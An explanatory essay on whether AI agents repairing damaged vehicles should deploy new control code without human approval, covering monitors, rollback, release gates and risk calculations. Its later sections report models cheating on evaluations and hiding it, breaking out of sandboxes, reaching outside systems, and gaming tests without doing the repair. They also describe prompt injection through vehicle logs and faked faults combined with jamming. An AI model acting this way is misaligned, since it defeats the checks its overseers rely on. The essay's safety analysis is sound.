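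The commands need protection too. In the 1995 design, the new controller could communicate with the outside world only through the trusted safety unit, which could cut it off. The same arrangement would stop an agent's code from sending commands straight to the motors. The monitor should accept a command only if it is at least -1 and at most 1. This test also rejects NaN, which passes through the clamp described earlier.

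Separate memory does not help if the shared operating system crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that an operating system crash can stop the fallback and the monitor too. Sha suggests building the trusted part into a programmable chip, where operating system faults can't affect it. The chip would also keep working if the accident damaged the agent's computer, provided it had its own power and sensor connections.

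An agent could still influence the monitor through the data it supplies. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers should protect the monitor from corruption by data that has not passed the required checks, which includes the agent's estimate of the damage. If the agent reports g = 2 when the true value is 1, it doubles the permitted tilt without changing the monitor's code.

Engineers can avoid this by writing the rule for adjusting the limit before launch and having trusted software estimate g. The monitor can then accept the agent's estimate only if it is lower than the trusted one, which makes the limit stricter. The fallback should not use the agent's estimate, because one that is far too low would raise the fallback's gain enough to destabilise the vehicle.

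## Deployment and rollback

After a new controller passes its tests, it still has to take over from the program controlling the vehicle. If it performs badly, the previous program may have to resume control within seconds. Engineers normally replace control software while the machine is switched off, but an agent repairing a vehicle mid-mission has to replace it between two passes of the control loop.

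### Two copies and a shadow run

The vehicle usually keeps two complete copies of its control software in separate areas of storage. One copy runs while the agent writes the new version over the other, so an interrupted write can't damage the running program. The computer then checks that the new copy is complete and changes a single small record that specifies which copy to run.

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard when it moves a running program from one computer to another. The first computer stops the program but keeps its copy until the second confirms that the program has started. If no confirmation arrives, the first computer restarts the program. Wactorz runs household and factory automation, where a short stop usually does no harm. A flight controller can't stop even briefly, so the old version has to keep sending commands until the new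 one is ready.

Before the new version takes any control of the vehicle, it can run in shadow mode. It receives the same sensor readings as the active controller, at the same time, and calculates its own commands, which the computer records but does not execute. A shadow run reveals slow code, memory leaks and NaN commands. It also exposes a missing minus sign, because the two controllers' commands then point in opposite directions.

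A shadow run can't show whether the new controller would stabilise the vehicle, because the vehicle responds only to the active controller. Suppose the one-axis vehicle has lost half its actuators and has a delay of 0.3 seconds. The fallback with k = 3 is flying it, and the agent proposes k = 6. In shadow mode, the proposed commands are twice the fallback's, but they look reasonable because the fallback keeps the tilt small. The growing swings described earlier begin once k = 6 takes control.

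Comparing the new version's commands with the active version's is also less useful after a fault. In ordinary updates, a large difference between them is a warning sign. But if the active version is still the original controller with k = 1.5, a correct repair has to differ from it.

### Handing over the controller's memory

The rule u = -3z depends only on the current tilt, so a new copy can start at any moment. Many controllers also carry a memory. Suppose a steady gust pushes the damaged one-axis vehicle at 0.2 per second. The fallback alone would let it lean at 0.2, so engineers add a correction c:

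u = -3z + c, with dc/dt = -0.25z

c keeps changing while the vehicle leans, then settles at -0.2, which cancels the gust and leaves the vehicle level. If the computer then loads a fresh copy of the same controller code with c = 0, the command jumps from -0.2 to 0. Ignoring delay, the vehicle tips to about 0.15 before c recovers.

Bumpless transfer keeps the actuator command from jumping when a new controller takes over. Each controller here computes its command as -k × tilt + c, and the new controller's starting value of c is chosen so that its first command matches the old controller's last one. If the tilt is 0.05 at the switch, the old controller, with k = 3 and c = -0.2, gives -3 × 0.05 - 0.2 = -0.35. A new controller with k = 4 gives the same command if it starts with c = -0.15, since -4 × 0.05 - 0.15 = -0.35.

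For controllers with more memory, the method in *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) picks the starting state that would have made the new controller's last input and output match the real ones as closely as possible. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes another method, in which each controller calculates only the change in the command and a shared part of the program adds up the changes. Switching controllers then affects the next change but not the total so far. In an experiment, this method gave smooth switches both in a steady state and in the middle of a movement.

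After a fault, a smooth handover can be the wrong goal. At a tilt of 0.3, the original controller commands -0.45, but stopping the damaged vehicle from tipping further takes a command stronger than -0.6. A new controller that starts from -0.45 to avoid a jump loses time that the vehicle may not have. With k = 3, the command should go straight to -0.9. The agent should therefore carry over the old controller's estimate of the gust, but not its response to the tilt, which is too weak for the damaged vehicle.

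Some machines don't allow a smooth handover. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) reports that on the G1, a commercial humanoid robot, an outside controller can take over the motors from the factory software only after the robot has entered a damped state. This took 120 to 210 milliseconds in the paper's measurements. If the damaged one-axis vehicle went without commands for 210 milliseconds, its tilt would grow by about half, enough to take a tilt of 0.33 past the limit of 0.5. An agent needs to know about such a gap before it plans a switch, because the gap can do more harm than the old controller.

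### The trial period and the watchdog

A new version should start on trial, with the monitor and fallback ready to take over. A longer trial can reveal errors that grow more slowly. For example, if a version with k = 6 takes control when the tilt has a ripple of 0.001, the swings double every 0.76 seconds. After one second they reach only about 0.0025, which sensor noise may hide. After five seconds they are close to 0.1, which is easy to see and still small enough for the fallback to correct.

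Other errors, such as data slowly filling the memory, take longer to appear. A trial in calm air also doesn't test the response to a gust. The agent can lengthen the trial or add gentle manoeuvres, but every extra test on a damaged vehicle carries some risk.

A watchdog timer handles the case where the new program stops running. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that restarts the computer unless the control program resets it in time. For a loop that runs 400 times a second, a limit of 10 milliseconds would allow four missed cycles. The watchdog only checks that the program is still running, so it would not catch an error such as a missing minus sign, which can tip the vehicle over while the program keeps resetting the counter on time.

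Restarting may also take too long. Without commands, the one-axis vehicle's deviation grows more than sevenfold in one second, so the damaged vehicle would be lost if it started from a tilt above 0.07. A fast vehicle needs a watchdog that hands control to a fallback on another processor while the main computer restarts.

The restarted computer must not load the same faulty program again. Engineers can prevent this by marking a new version as unconfirmed until its trial ends. If the computer restarts before then, the start-up program loads the other copy. This works well for an ordinary update, but on the damaged vehicle the other copy may be the original controller, which can no longer fly it.

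### What rollback restores

Rollback means returning to an earlier software version after a new one has gone into service. For a website, this often repairs most of the damage, but rolling back a vehicle's software doesn't restore its earlier position, speed, fuel or surroundings. If a drone flies off course at 10 metres per second for eight seconds, the old version regains control 80 metres from where the drone should be, with less charge in the battery and perhaps a wall ahead.

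In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) survey robots that improve through their own experience. They point out that even a perfect rollback restores only the computer's state and can't undo a crushed object or a damaged gripper. They conclude that limits on trials and a way to stop them must be in place before a new version goes into use. In the extreme case of JAXA's Hitomi satellite, correct thruster settings were of no use once the solar panels had broken off.

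A rollback should restore the old code and settings but keep the current estimates of position, speed and fuel. If a drone travelling at 10 metres per second restored all its memory from eight seconds earlier, its software would place it 80 metres from its true position. The rollback should also keep the record of completed actions, or the vehicle might try to release its cargo twice.

Luo and colleagues recommend that a rollback restore a compatible set of components instead of a single file, because an earlier program may not work with a newer model, memory format or supporting software. For example, an agent might change a shared tilt measurement from radians to degrees and update the controller to match. Restoring only the old controller would cause it to interpret degrees as radians.

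### When the last working version no longer works

Rollback usually restores the last version known to work. For the one-axis vehicle, that is the controller with k = 1.5, which may have flown for years without trouble. After half the actuators stop, the deviation under this controller doubles every 1.4 seconds, ignoring delay.

Suppose the agent's new controller malfunctions and the tilt has reached 0.2 when the monitor intervenes. If the computer goes back to k = 1.5, the vehicle passes its limit of 0.5 after about 1.8 seconds. If it switches to the fallback with k = 3, the tilt halves every 0.7 seconds. Both programs are old and well tested, but only the fallback suits the vehicle after the fault.

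Luo and colleagues make a recommendation that would help here. They want every stored skill or program to carry a record of the conditions under which it is valid, including its physical limits and the evidence that it worked. For the one-axis vehicle with a delay of 0.3 seconds, g·k has to lie between 2 and about 4.04, which gives these records:

| Stored controller | Effectiveness g for which it is stable | Suits the healthy vehicle (g = 2) | Suits the damaged vehicle (g = 1) |
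|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.5 | 1.33 to 2.69 | Yes | No |
| k = 3 | 0.67 to 1.35 | No | Yes |
| k = 6 | 0.33 to 0.67 | No | No |

With such a table, trusted software can choose which version to restore based on the current value of g instead of by date. It should do this as soon as it detects the fault, before the agent tries anything new, and change the start-up program's default at the same time. If a loose connector then slips back into place and g returns to 2, the software can use the same table to switch back to k = 1.5. Keeping k = 3 would make the recovered vehicle swing out of control.

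The choice still depends on the diagnosis. If the evidence shows only that g is between 1 and 1.6, no controller in the table is stable over the whole range. Luo and colleagues note that a hardware change can invalidate behaviour that no software rollback can restore. When none of the stored controllers suits the hardware, the vehicle needs new code and has no safe version to return to if that code fails.

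A correct version of the control code can save the damaged vehicle only if the switch to it happens early enough. Without delay, a full command in the right direction can save the vehicle from any tilt below 0.5. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the actuators keep carrying out old commands for that long after the switch. If a faulty controller has been giving the full command in the wrong direction, a vehicle tilted about 0.05 at the switch reaches 0.5 before the new commands take effect, and no version of the software can then save it.

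### A gate and a rollback rule, measured

Few studies measure how well release checks and rollback work on robots. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does so with simulated robot arms. Each skill module is a neural network that produces the arm's movements. As the modules keep learning, a promotion gate selects which new versions go into use.

The gate experiment used the hardest of six tasks, in which two arms bring a peg and a plate together and push the peg into the hole. The researchers made four runs of 13 rounds of learning. In three rounds of each run, they spoiled the new version by adding random noise to the networks' weights, which gave 12 damaged versions in all. They then compared three release rules:

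| Release rule | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in score when a damaged version appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, and release only if the score is within 10% of the current version's | 12 of 12, before release | None |
| Release everything | None | 14.5% |
| Release everything, and roll back if the score falls more than 15% below its recent level | 9 of 12, after release | 17.6% |

The gate's perfect score in 12 trials is limited evidence of its reliability. The researchers chose the amount of noise so that the damaged versions would do clearly worse, and tests showed losses of 16% to 36% against a threshold of 10%. The sample is also small. If the 12 trials were independent, a gate with a true catch rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of catching every damaged version. But each of the four runs supplied three trials, so they weren't fully independent. If each run is counted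 as one trial, a gate with a true catch rate of only 47% would have about the same chance of a perfect score.

The gate also rejected 22.5% of the versions that contained no added noise. Qin and colleagues call these versions clean but don't claim that all of them were improvements, since ordinary learning can also make a network worse. The rejection rate was zero in two runs and 40% and 50% in the others. If a damaged vehicle has a good fallback, such rejections mostly just delay the repair. If half of all sound repairs fail the gate, the agent needs two attempts on average, and without a fallback the second may come too late.

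The rollback rule never reacted to a clean version. It missed three damaged versions, all in the same run, where scores fell by 6% to 13%, less than the 15% drop the rule tolerates. In a further test with six noise levels, the rule caught no damaged versions at the four lowest levels, 5 of 12 at the fifth and 11 of 12 at the highest. Because a fixed threshold lets smaller losses through, anyone who uses one has to decide whether those losses are acceptable for the vehicle.

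The rule's slowness is a bigger obstacle for vehicles, because it compares average scores over whole rounds of simulated tasks. If the control code is missing a minus sign, the damaged one-axis vehicle goes from a tilt of 0.05 to its limit in about half a second. The rule could detect a controller that wastes fuel over several days, but catching one that tips the vehicle over requires a much faster check.

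A hardware fault would also make the gate unreliable, because it compares new versions with the one in use. In a simulator of the healthy vehicle with a delay of 0.3 seconds, k = 3 is unstable, so the gate would reject the correct repair and keep k = 1.5. In a simulator of the damaged vehicle, the vehicle falls over with k = 1.5, so almost any other controller would perform at least as well. The gate needs a model of the present hardware and a fixed standard, such as recovery from a tilt of 0.3 within five seconds.

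In one arrangement in the same study, four modules took turns on a fixed schedule of 62 simulation steps each. They often got the peg into the hole, but then the next module took over and lost it. When the researchers let the successful module keep control, the success rate rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, improving in all four runs. A vehicle should likewise change controllers when its state is suitable for the new one, rather than on a fixed schedule.

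These results all come from neural networks trained by trial and error, not from code that an agent wrote. The system's design includes a language model that edits programs after failures, but Qin and colleagues report that this part was never built and that a simpler stand-in never ran. Code is easier to check than a network's weights because people and programs can read it and see exactly what changed between versions. A gate can evaluate new weights only by how they perform.

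### The shield that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues also tested a safety shield that checked movement commands before they reached the arm. They deliberately sent unsafe commands and counted how often the robot broke a limit. On the five one-arm tasks, the shield removed 98% to 100% of the violations. On the two-arm task, it removed only 35% because it checked only the first arm. The robot completed none of the tasks with the shield on.

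The cause was a misplaced forbidden zone. It was meant to be 10 centimetres wide, but the software added an 8-centimetre margin on every side, and the resulting box lay in the middle of the space where the arm had to work. Whenever the arm was inside the box, the shield replaced its whole command with zeros, which happened on 75% to 100% of all steps.

The zero success rate is weak evidence by itself, because most of the tasks used untrained networks and only the two-arm task had any success without the shield, in one of 50 attempts. The number of discarded commands is far more convincing, because a robot that can't move for most of the test will break few limits and finish few tasks, however good its controller is.

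A second error was in the released software, where the shield never received the arm's position. It used zero instead, a point inside the forbidden box, so it blocked every command. The original evaluation recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, so nothing in the results looked wrong.

Qin and colleagues recommend checking a shield on a known good movement before testing it on bad ones. An agent that has just adjusted a vehicle's limits after a fault could run this check with little effort. On the one-axis vehicle, a shield that sends zeros would be dangerous as well as useless.

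### Releasing new software in stages

Much the same team built a more elaborate release process in *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). Each new version goes through registration, compatibility checks, isolated tests, a shadow run, activation, monitoring and, if necessary, rollback. The compatibility checks establish whether the rest of the system can call the new version, whether the existing safety rules cover what it does, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the system can still recover if it fails.

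The last of these questions is the most relevant to a damaged vehicle. A new controller may fly well and still remove the signal that triggers the fallback, as the language model did when it rewrote the swarm leader's program. The researchers estimated from recorded runs that leaving out the recovery check before activation would cut the success rate of later rollbacks from 80% to 58%. They did not repeat the whole experiment without the check.

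In tests on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects, the compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty versions and let all 18 sound ones through. The six faulty versions that passed were borderline cases, left for the later stages. In a longer comparison with 15 runs of six updates, the unsafe activation rate in the final round was 60% with immediate replacement and zero with the staged process. Task success was 73% with immediate replacement and 67% with the staged process, a difference that could be due to chance.

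The shadow runs found 40% of the problems caught before activation, including every case of a skill that kept retrying. The isolated tests had missed all of those cases, apparently because they didn't reproduce the timing of live operation. An agent on a vehicle faces the same gap between its simulator and the real control loop.

Rollback was less dependable. When the researchers added sensor noise, slowed the actuators or changed the conditions after an update was in use, returning to the earlier version restored safe operation in about 80% of cases. That failure rate is high for a final safeguard but not surprising, because the earlier version has to work with the same noisy sensor or slow actuator that disrupted the new one.

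In a separate experiment with three sets of safety rules, the process caught every faulty version, but its error rate was between 54% and 64%. The paper labels this the rate of falsely accepted versions, but its explanation describes rejected ones. If the explanation is right, the process rejected more than half of the sound updates, and the test in which it accepted all 18 overstates how reliably it accepts them.

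A strict acceptance test can block progress, but having none seems to be worse when an agent makes many changes in a row. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which one agent repeatedly revised the software around another agent that controlled a simulated robot. Accepting every revision made the robot perform worse within a few rounds. Accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%. They also recommend checking each task separately, because the average can improve even when the new version fails a task the old one could do.

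### Changes between missions on a real robot

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes release rules for a real four-legged robot. The software sits above the robot's walking and navigation programs, chooses which skill to use and checks whether it worked. It can propose changes to its own task templates, choice of skills and recovery rules, but not to the programs that move the legs.

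A proposed change has to preserve the safety rules, pass a fixed set of tests, improve a measure chosen in advance and be authorised for release. The software component that proposes changes can't weaken these conditions. An accepted change takes effect only between missions, and if it fails, the robot returns to the last accepted version.

Waiting until a mission ends to change controllers avoids most handover problems, since a resting robot has no tilt to control and no half-finished movement. A damaged rover could likewise park first, but an aircraft that loses a motor has to change its controller before it can land.

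The robot performed well in a test of ordinary operation. After a spoken request, it walked about 18 metres to a storage area, took eight photographs, sent a report, walked back and announced the result in just over four minutes. Wang and colleagues also describe how they would evaluate the robot's changes to its own software, but they report no results, so there is no evidence yet that the rollback procedure works, though its design is sensible.

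One of their walks shows how a simple acceptance test can go wrong. The robot had to complete a circuit and return to its starting point. It began 23 centimetres from the goal, within the permitted 40, so a test that checked only its position would have passed before it took a step. The software also required the robot to leave and come back. A trial of a new flight controller needs a similar condition, or a vehicle that starts level could pass even if the controller corrected nothing.

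The system also guards against repeating actions after a restart. Each request has an identifier, and if the same request arrives twice, the software returns the existing record instead of starting the movement again. This works only if the program that carries out the movement also recognises the duplicate. A spacecraft that restarts during an engine burn would need the same protection, because a rollback can't recover the fuel used by a repeated burn.

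### Code that repairs itself

Wactorz comes closest to an agent that repairs its own code in service. A language model writes small Python programs in response to requests in everyday language, such as turning on a lamp when a camera sees a person. If a program keeps producing errors, the system sends the program's code and the error message back to the model, which writes a corrected version that continues with the stored data.

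In the demonstration, a user asked for a program that counted how often a person appeared and deliberately divided by zero once the count reached ten. The error occurred three times in four seconds. The language model rewrote the code, and the lamp kept working. The count continued from ten because the system kept the program's memory through the repair. A controller would likewise have to keep its estimate of a steady gust.

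This was a single run, and Kasnesis and colleagues give no success rate for repairs. They also point out that the repaired program no longer divided by zero, even though the user had asked for a program that did. The repair got the code running again but did not show that it still did its job. If a program keeps crashing, the system waits longer before each restart, up to an hour. That delay is reasonable for a lamp but would make the restart useless for a flight controller.

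A similar repair could make the one-axis vehicle fall. The diagnostic program described earlier estimates the effectiveness as g = 2 + residual/u, and fails when the command u is zero. An agent trying only to remove the error could replace residual/u with zero, so that g is always 2. The program would then run without errors and pass every unit test for invalid numbers. But the rule k = 3/g would give a gain of 1.5, which would return the damaged vehicle to the controller that lets it fall.

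## Should the agent deploy code without human approval?

When a new controller has passed its onboard tests, the agent can put it into service at once, or send it to a person and wait for an answer. The argument for going ahead without waiting has five premises:

1. Some faults have no prepared response.
2. People cannot answer in time.
3. Staying on the fallback costs more than the repair risks.
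4. Onboard checks separate good repairs from bad ones.
5. The agent pursues its task and stays within its authority.

All five conditions have to hold for the same vehicle at the same time. A parked rover may have a fault that nobody prepared for, but it can wait days for an answer. A falling drone can't wait, but an agent can't write code for it in time either.

### Faults that nobody prepared for

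Some faults disable a vehicle's usual means of control but leave other hardware that could control it. Examples include a one-axis vehicle that has lost its actuators but still has a cargo arm, and the L-1011 whose crew controlled its pitch with the engines.

Better preparation, such as listing the arm as a spare actuator, would close many of these gaps. Nearly every vehicle also has some prepared response, even if it is only to land or enter safe mode. But no list of faults is complete, and a collision can cause a combination of damage that nobody would anticipate. We don't yet know how often this leaves a vehicle that only new code can save.

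The agent has no need to write a new controller if a stored one suits the damaged vehicle, so any permission to deploy code without human approval should cover only cases where none does. Trusted software could enforce this limit by checking every stored controller against the current estimate of the damage before letting the agent deploy new code.

### When people cannot answer in time

*LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), a University of Toronto thesis on using a language model to control a spacecraft, lists NASA's reasons for onboard autonomy, including decisions that must be made faster than the radio link allows and decisions that need more data than the spacecraft can send home. Its test case is a probe orbiting Saturn's moon Enceladus, where Maranto puts the communication delay at an hour. A probe in the ocean beneath the moon's ice might have almost no contact with Earth for its whole mission.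 On Earth, jamming can cut off a drone even within sight of its operator.

Speed is a weaker reason than it seems. With its old controller running, the damaged one-axis vehicle has 4.6 seconds, which is too short for a person and for the agent. Skipping approval helps only when

agent's time < time the vehicle can wait < people's time

Suppose the agent needs ten minutes for a repair and a ground team needs two hours to review it. Near Mars, the round-trip signal delay adds as much as 44 minutes.

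| Situation | Time the vehicle can wait | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| One-axis vehicle on its old controller | 4.6 seconds | Neither, only a stored fallback |
| Drone over the sea, stable on a fallback, link jammed, 20 minutes of battery | 20 minutes | The agent |
| Spacecraft near Mars, stable in safe mode | Weeks | The agent or the ground team |
| Spacecraft near Mars, an hour before the burn that puts it into orbit | 1 hour | The agent |

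A good fallback weakens the case for letting the agent deploy code without human approval, because it gives both people and the agent more time. The case still holds for vehicles that are out of contact or face a fixed deadline.

People can also decide quickly when the choice is simple. DroneXL describes a demonstration in which Lockheed Martin's software detected a simulated fuel problem on a drone and offered new mission plans within seconds. The operator picked one, and the software passed the remaining tasks to a second drone and sent the first one home. An operator can see on a map whether a route leads home, but finding a missing minus sign in 200 lines of control code takes much longer, so an approval given in seconds would do little to catch such errors.

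### What a bad repair costs

Let G be the gain from a good repair and C the harm from a bad one, both compared with staying on the fallback. Suppose 10% of the agent's candidate repairs are bad, and the promotion gate catches 78% of the bad ones and rejects 22.5% of the good ones. The gate's two rates come from the tests on simulated robot arms described earlier.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are good and about 698 of them pass. Of the 100 bad ones, 22 pass. About 3% of the admitted repairs are then bad, and deploying them beats the fallback on average if

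698·G > 22·C

or C < 32·G. A bad repair may cost up to about 32 times what a good one gains before the fallback becomes the better choice.

The 10% is an assumption, and the gate's rates come from a different kind of machine, so it's worth varying them one or two at a time:

| Change to the example | Bad repairs among those admitted | Highest acceptable C, as a multiple of G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 32 |
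| Only 1% of candidates are bad | 0.3% | 349 |
| 30% of candidates are bad | 10.8% | 8 |
| The gate catches only 47% of bad candidates | 7.1% | 13 |
| The gate rejects half of the good candidates | 4.7% | 20 |
| The gate catches 75% of bad candidates and rejects no good ones | 2.7% | 36 |

The last row uses Qin and colleagues' test results for the compatibility checks in their staged release process. The result depends most on the share of bad candidates, which nobody has measured for repairs to damaged vehicles.

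If a bad repair destroys the vehicle and does no other harm, the multiple depends only on how much of the mission the vehicle could complete on the fallback and after a good repair. Suppose a rover could complete 60% on the fallback and 90% after a good repair. The potential loss, C, is 60 points and the potential gain, G, is 30, so C is only twice G and the agent should deploy the repair. If the figures are 95% and 97%, the rover would risk 95 points to gain 2. C is then 47.5 times G, and the rover should stay on the fallback. In general, the fallback is the better choice only if it preserves more than about 97% of what a good repair would achieve.

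The argument for letting a lone rover deploy its own code does not hold when people are nearby. A drone delivering a parcel over a crowded street gains very little from a better controller, while a crash could kill someone, a harm that far outweighs the value of the parcel. Deploying without approval could be justified only if the fallback itself endangers people, for example because the drone can no longer reach a clear place to land.

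Rollback reduces the average harm from a bad repair. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, it restored safe operation about 80% of the time. If it worked as often here and a rescued vehicle lost nothing, the acceptable harm from a complete loss would rise from 32 times G to about 159 times G. When the researchers removed the rollback mechanism, their system detected just as many bad versions, but the recovery rate fell to 4%.

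If the vehicle has time for only one candidate repair, the gate prevents 78 bad repairs per 1,000 but also discards about 202 good ones. It is then worth using only if the harm from a bad repair (C) is more than about 2.6 times the benefit of a good one (G). When the fallback is about to fail anyway, a bad repair can do little further harm, so trying an imperfect repair can be better than rejecting it.

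### When the agent and the gate share a mistake

The calculation assumes the gate's errors are independent of the agent's. But if the gate tests repairs in a simulation based on the agent's diagnosis, any error in the diagnosis will also be in the simulation.

Suppose half of the bad candidates come from a wrong diagnosis, and the gate catches none of these but still catches 78% of the other bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 61 bad ones pass instead of 22, and the acceptable harm falls from 32 times G to about 11 times G.

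Supporters of autonomy can answer that the gate that decides whether to deploy new code need not rely on the agent's diagnosis, because trusted software can estimate the damage separately and a monitored trial tests the repair on the real hardware. These safeguards help least with faults so unusual that the trusted software cannot represent them, which are also the faults for which new code is most useful.

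An agent learns from each rejected repair, as it should, but it can learn to pass the gate without repairing the vehicle. This can raise the share of bad repairs among those admitted above 3%, where it would stay if each new candidate were independent of the last. Whether the agent learns to do this depends partly on its ability and partly on what it is trying to achieve.

### Whether the agent stays within its authority

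Current models sometimes reach a goal by a route that their task forbids. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each. All five sometimes cheated by breaking a stated rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not allow. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to training. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the program it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

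Training seems to make agents less likely to use credentials or files from outside their sandbox. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

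Those percentages don't predict how often an agent would misbehave on a vehicle, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, which created an unusually strong incentive to do so. A defender of autonomy could add that a repair agent has an ordinary engineering problem to solve and no reason to escape.

But a damaged vehicle can also present a problem with no solution. In the earlier example, where g may be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, no fixed gain can pass the test legitimately. An agent told to produce a passing controller could then look for a way around the test. AISI saw something similar when it accidentally set up a test that no model could solve. One model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

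Maranto deliberately gave a GPT-4 agent an impossible mission in a spaceflight game. It had to bring back a surface sample from Enceladus, but its software had no landing command and blocked any manoeuvre below an altitude of 50 kilometres. The agent recognised that the mission was impossible in only three of five runs. In several runs it kept trying to plan a lower orbit, and in one it settled for 51 kilometres and burned fuel before recognising that it couldn't land. GPT-4 is an old model, so the more useful result is that the altitude limit held in every run, because ordinary software outside the agent enforced it.

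Even a small share of candidates written to pass the tests without repairing the vehicle would lower the acceptable harm from a bad repair. If 3% of all candidates are of this kind and the gate passes them all, and another 10% are bad in the ordinary way, the acceptable harm falls from 32 times G to about 13 times G.

Testing the agent before launch may not show how it will behave in service. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If an agent behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, a perfect record in simulated emergencies is weaker evidence of how it will act in a real one. An agent could also mistake a real emergency for a test and accept risks it would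 otherwise avoid.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so someone has to monitor them. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Reviewing records afterwards can also miss misbehaviour. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

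The vehicle's safety shouldn't depend on the onboard agent behaving well, even if it usually would. AISI drew much the same conclusion after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes that followed: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and redesigned tests. On a vehicle, the equivalents are separate memory, a command limit that the agent can't change, and a monitor that it can't switch off.

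### Faked faults and malicious text

An agent that works correctly can still do harm if someone deceives it. If the agent is allowed to rewrite the controller when it detects a fault, an attacker who can fake a fault can trigger a rewrite without accessing the control software.

An attacker could interfere with the sensors so that the healthy one-axis vehicle appears to have lost half its actuators. The agent would then double the gain, and the vehicle would swing out of control, as it did after the mistaken repair described earlier. The gate would approve the change if it used the same false readings. A measurement that the attacker can't influence, such as the current drawn by each motor, would expose the deception.

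Unlike ordinary adaptive controllers, language models read text and may follow instructions in it. An attacker may be able to put instructions into a vehicle's logs through device names, error messages or reports from other vehicles. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the agent only numbers and codes from a fixed list, though a strange fault is easier to diagnose from full logs. The programs that grant permissions should not read any free text.

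Jamming makes both attacks worse if the agent needs approval while the radio works but may act alone when it doesn't. An attacker can then fake a fault and jam the link, which removes the human reviewer when one is most needed. Losing the link should therefore not be enough to let the agent deploy code without approval. Trusted software should also have to confirm the fault and establish that the vehicle can't safely wait.

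### Many small repairs

A long mission may need several repairs, and each new one can interfere with earlier ones. If 3% of accepted repairs are bad and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad repair in ten is about 26%.

Repairs that work individually can also cause trouble together. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied software agents that wrote new rules for themselves after a failure. A gate outside the agents' control filtered the rules. Where recordings allowed, it replayed the original failure and up to two tasks whose results were worth protecting.

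The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. Of the 383 rules rejected because of replay results, 211 (55%) had improved the result on the original failure but made something else worse. A gate that checked only whether the failure had gone away would have accepted all 211. An agent on a vehicle could make the same mistake by correcting a tilt with a controller that drains the battery.

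In one set of runs, performance declined even though every permanent rule had passed the gate. The average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, the agent's advantage over an unmodified copy fell from 0.017 to -0.016. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules contradicted each other or competed for the model's attention. This was one of five configurations with such detailed data, and three of the five trended upwards. The experiments involved written rules for office and programming tasks, not controllers.

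A vehicle could limit this kind of drift by allowing only a few repairs before a person has to review them all together. Each new version should also pass the tests for every earlier repair, except those that trusted software has removed because the latest damage makes them impossible to pass.

### Between approving everything and approving nothing

Operators can choose from several arrangements that give the agent some freedom without giving it all of it.

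| Arrangement | What the agent may deploy without an answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every change | Nothing | No help for a vehicle out of contact |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Changes rated as low-risk | The rating may be wrong after a fault |
| Limits approved in advance | Any change within the limits | The limits may exclude the repair that the vehicle needs |
| Human veto | Any change, after a waiting period | A broken link looks like consent |

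Maranto's requirements for future spacecraft would bar the agent from carrying out operations above a certain level of risk without permission from mission control, which could also override it. Another requirement would let the agent rewrite the code of the spacecraft's subsystems. Maranto calls this one a thought experiment and suggests that such code should first pass functional tests on board, and that agents should get more permissions as engineers come to trust them. He did not build or test the risk limit or the code rewriting.

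The cost calculation suggests where such a threshold might lie. Suppose a human reviewer catches half of the bad repairs that pass the gate and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones, and that waiting for the review loses a fifth of a good repair's gain. If C is less than about 18 times G, the agent should deploy at once. Between 18 and 46 times G, it should wait for the reviewer. Above 46 times G, the vehicle should stay on its fallback. The reviewer's figures are guesses, but review is generally most valuable when a mistake would do serious harm and the repair is still worth attempting.

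A risk threshold for deploying code without approval should treat severity separately from likelihood. In his own risk analysis, Maranto multiplies likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 4, so a frequent nuisance (4 × 1) scores the same as an unlikely loss of the spacecraft (1 × 4). Any change that could hurt people should need human approval, however unlikely the harm. The agent shouldn't do the scoring, because an optimistic estimate would let it deploy code without review.

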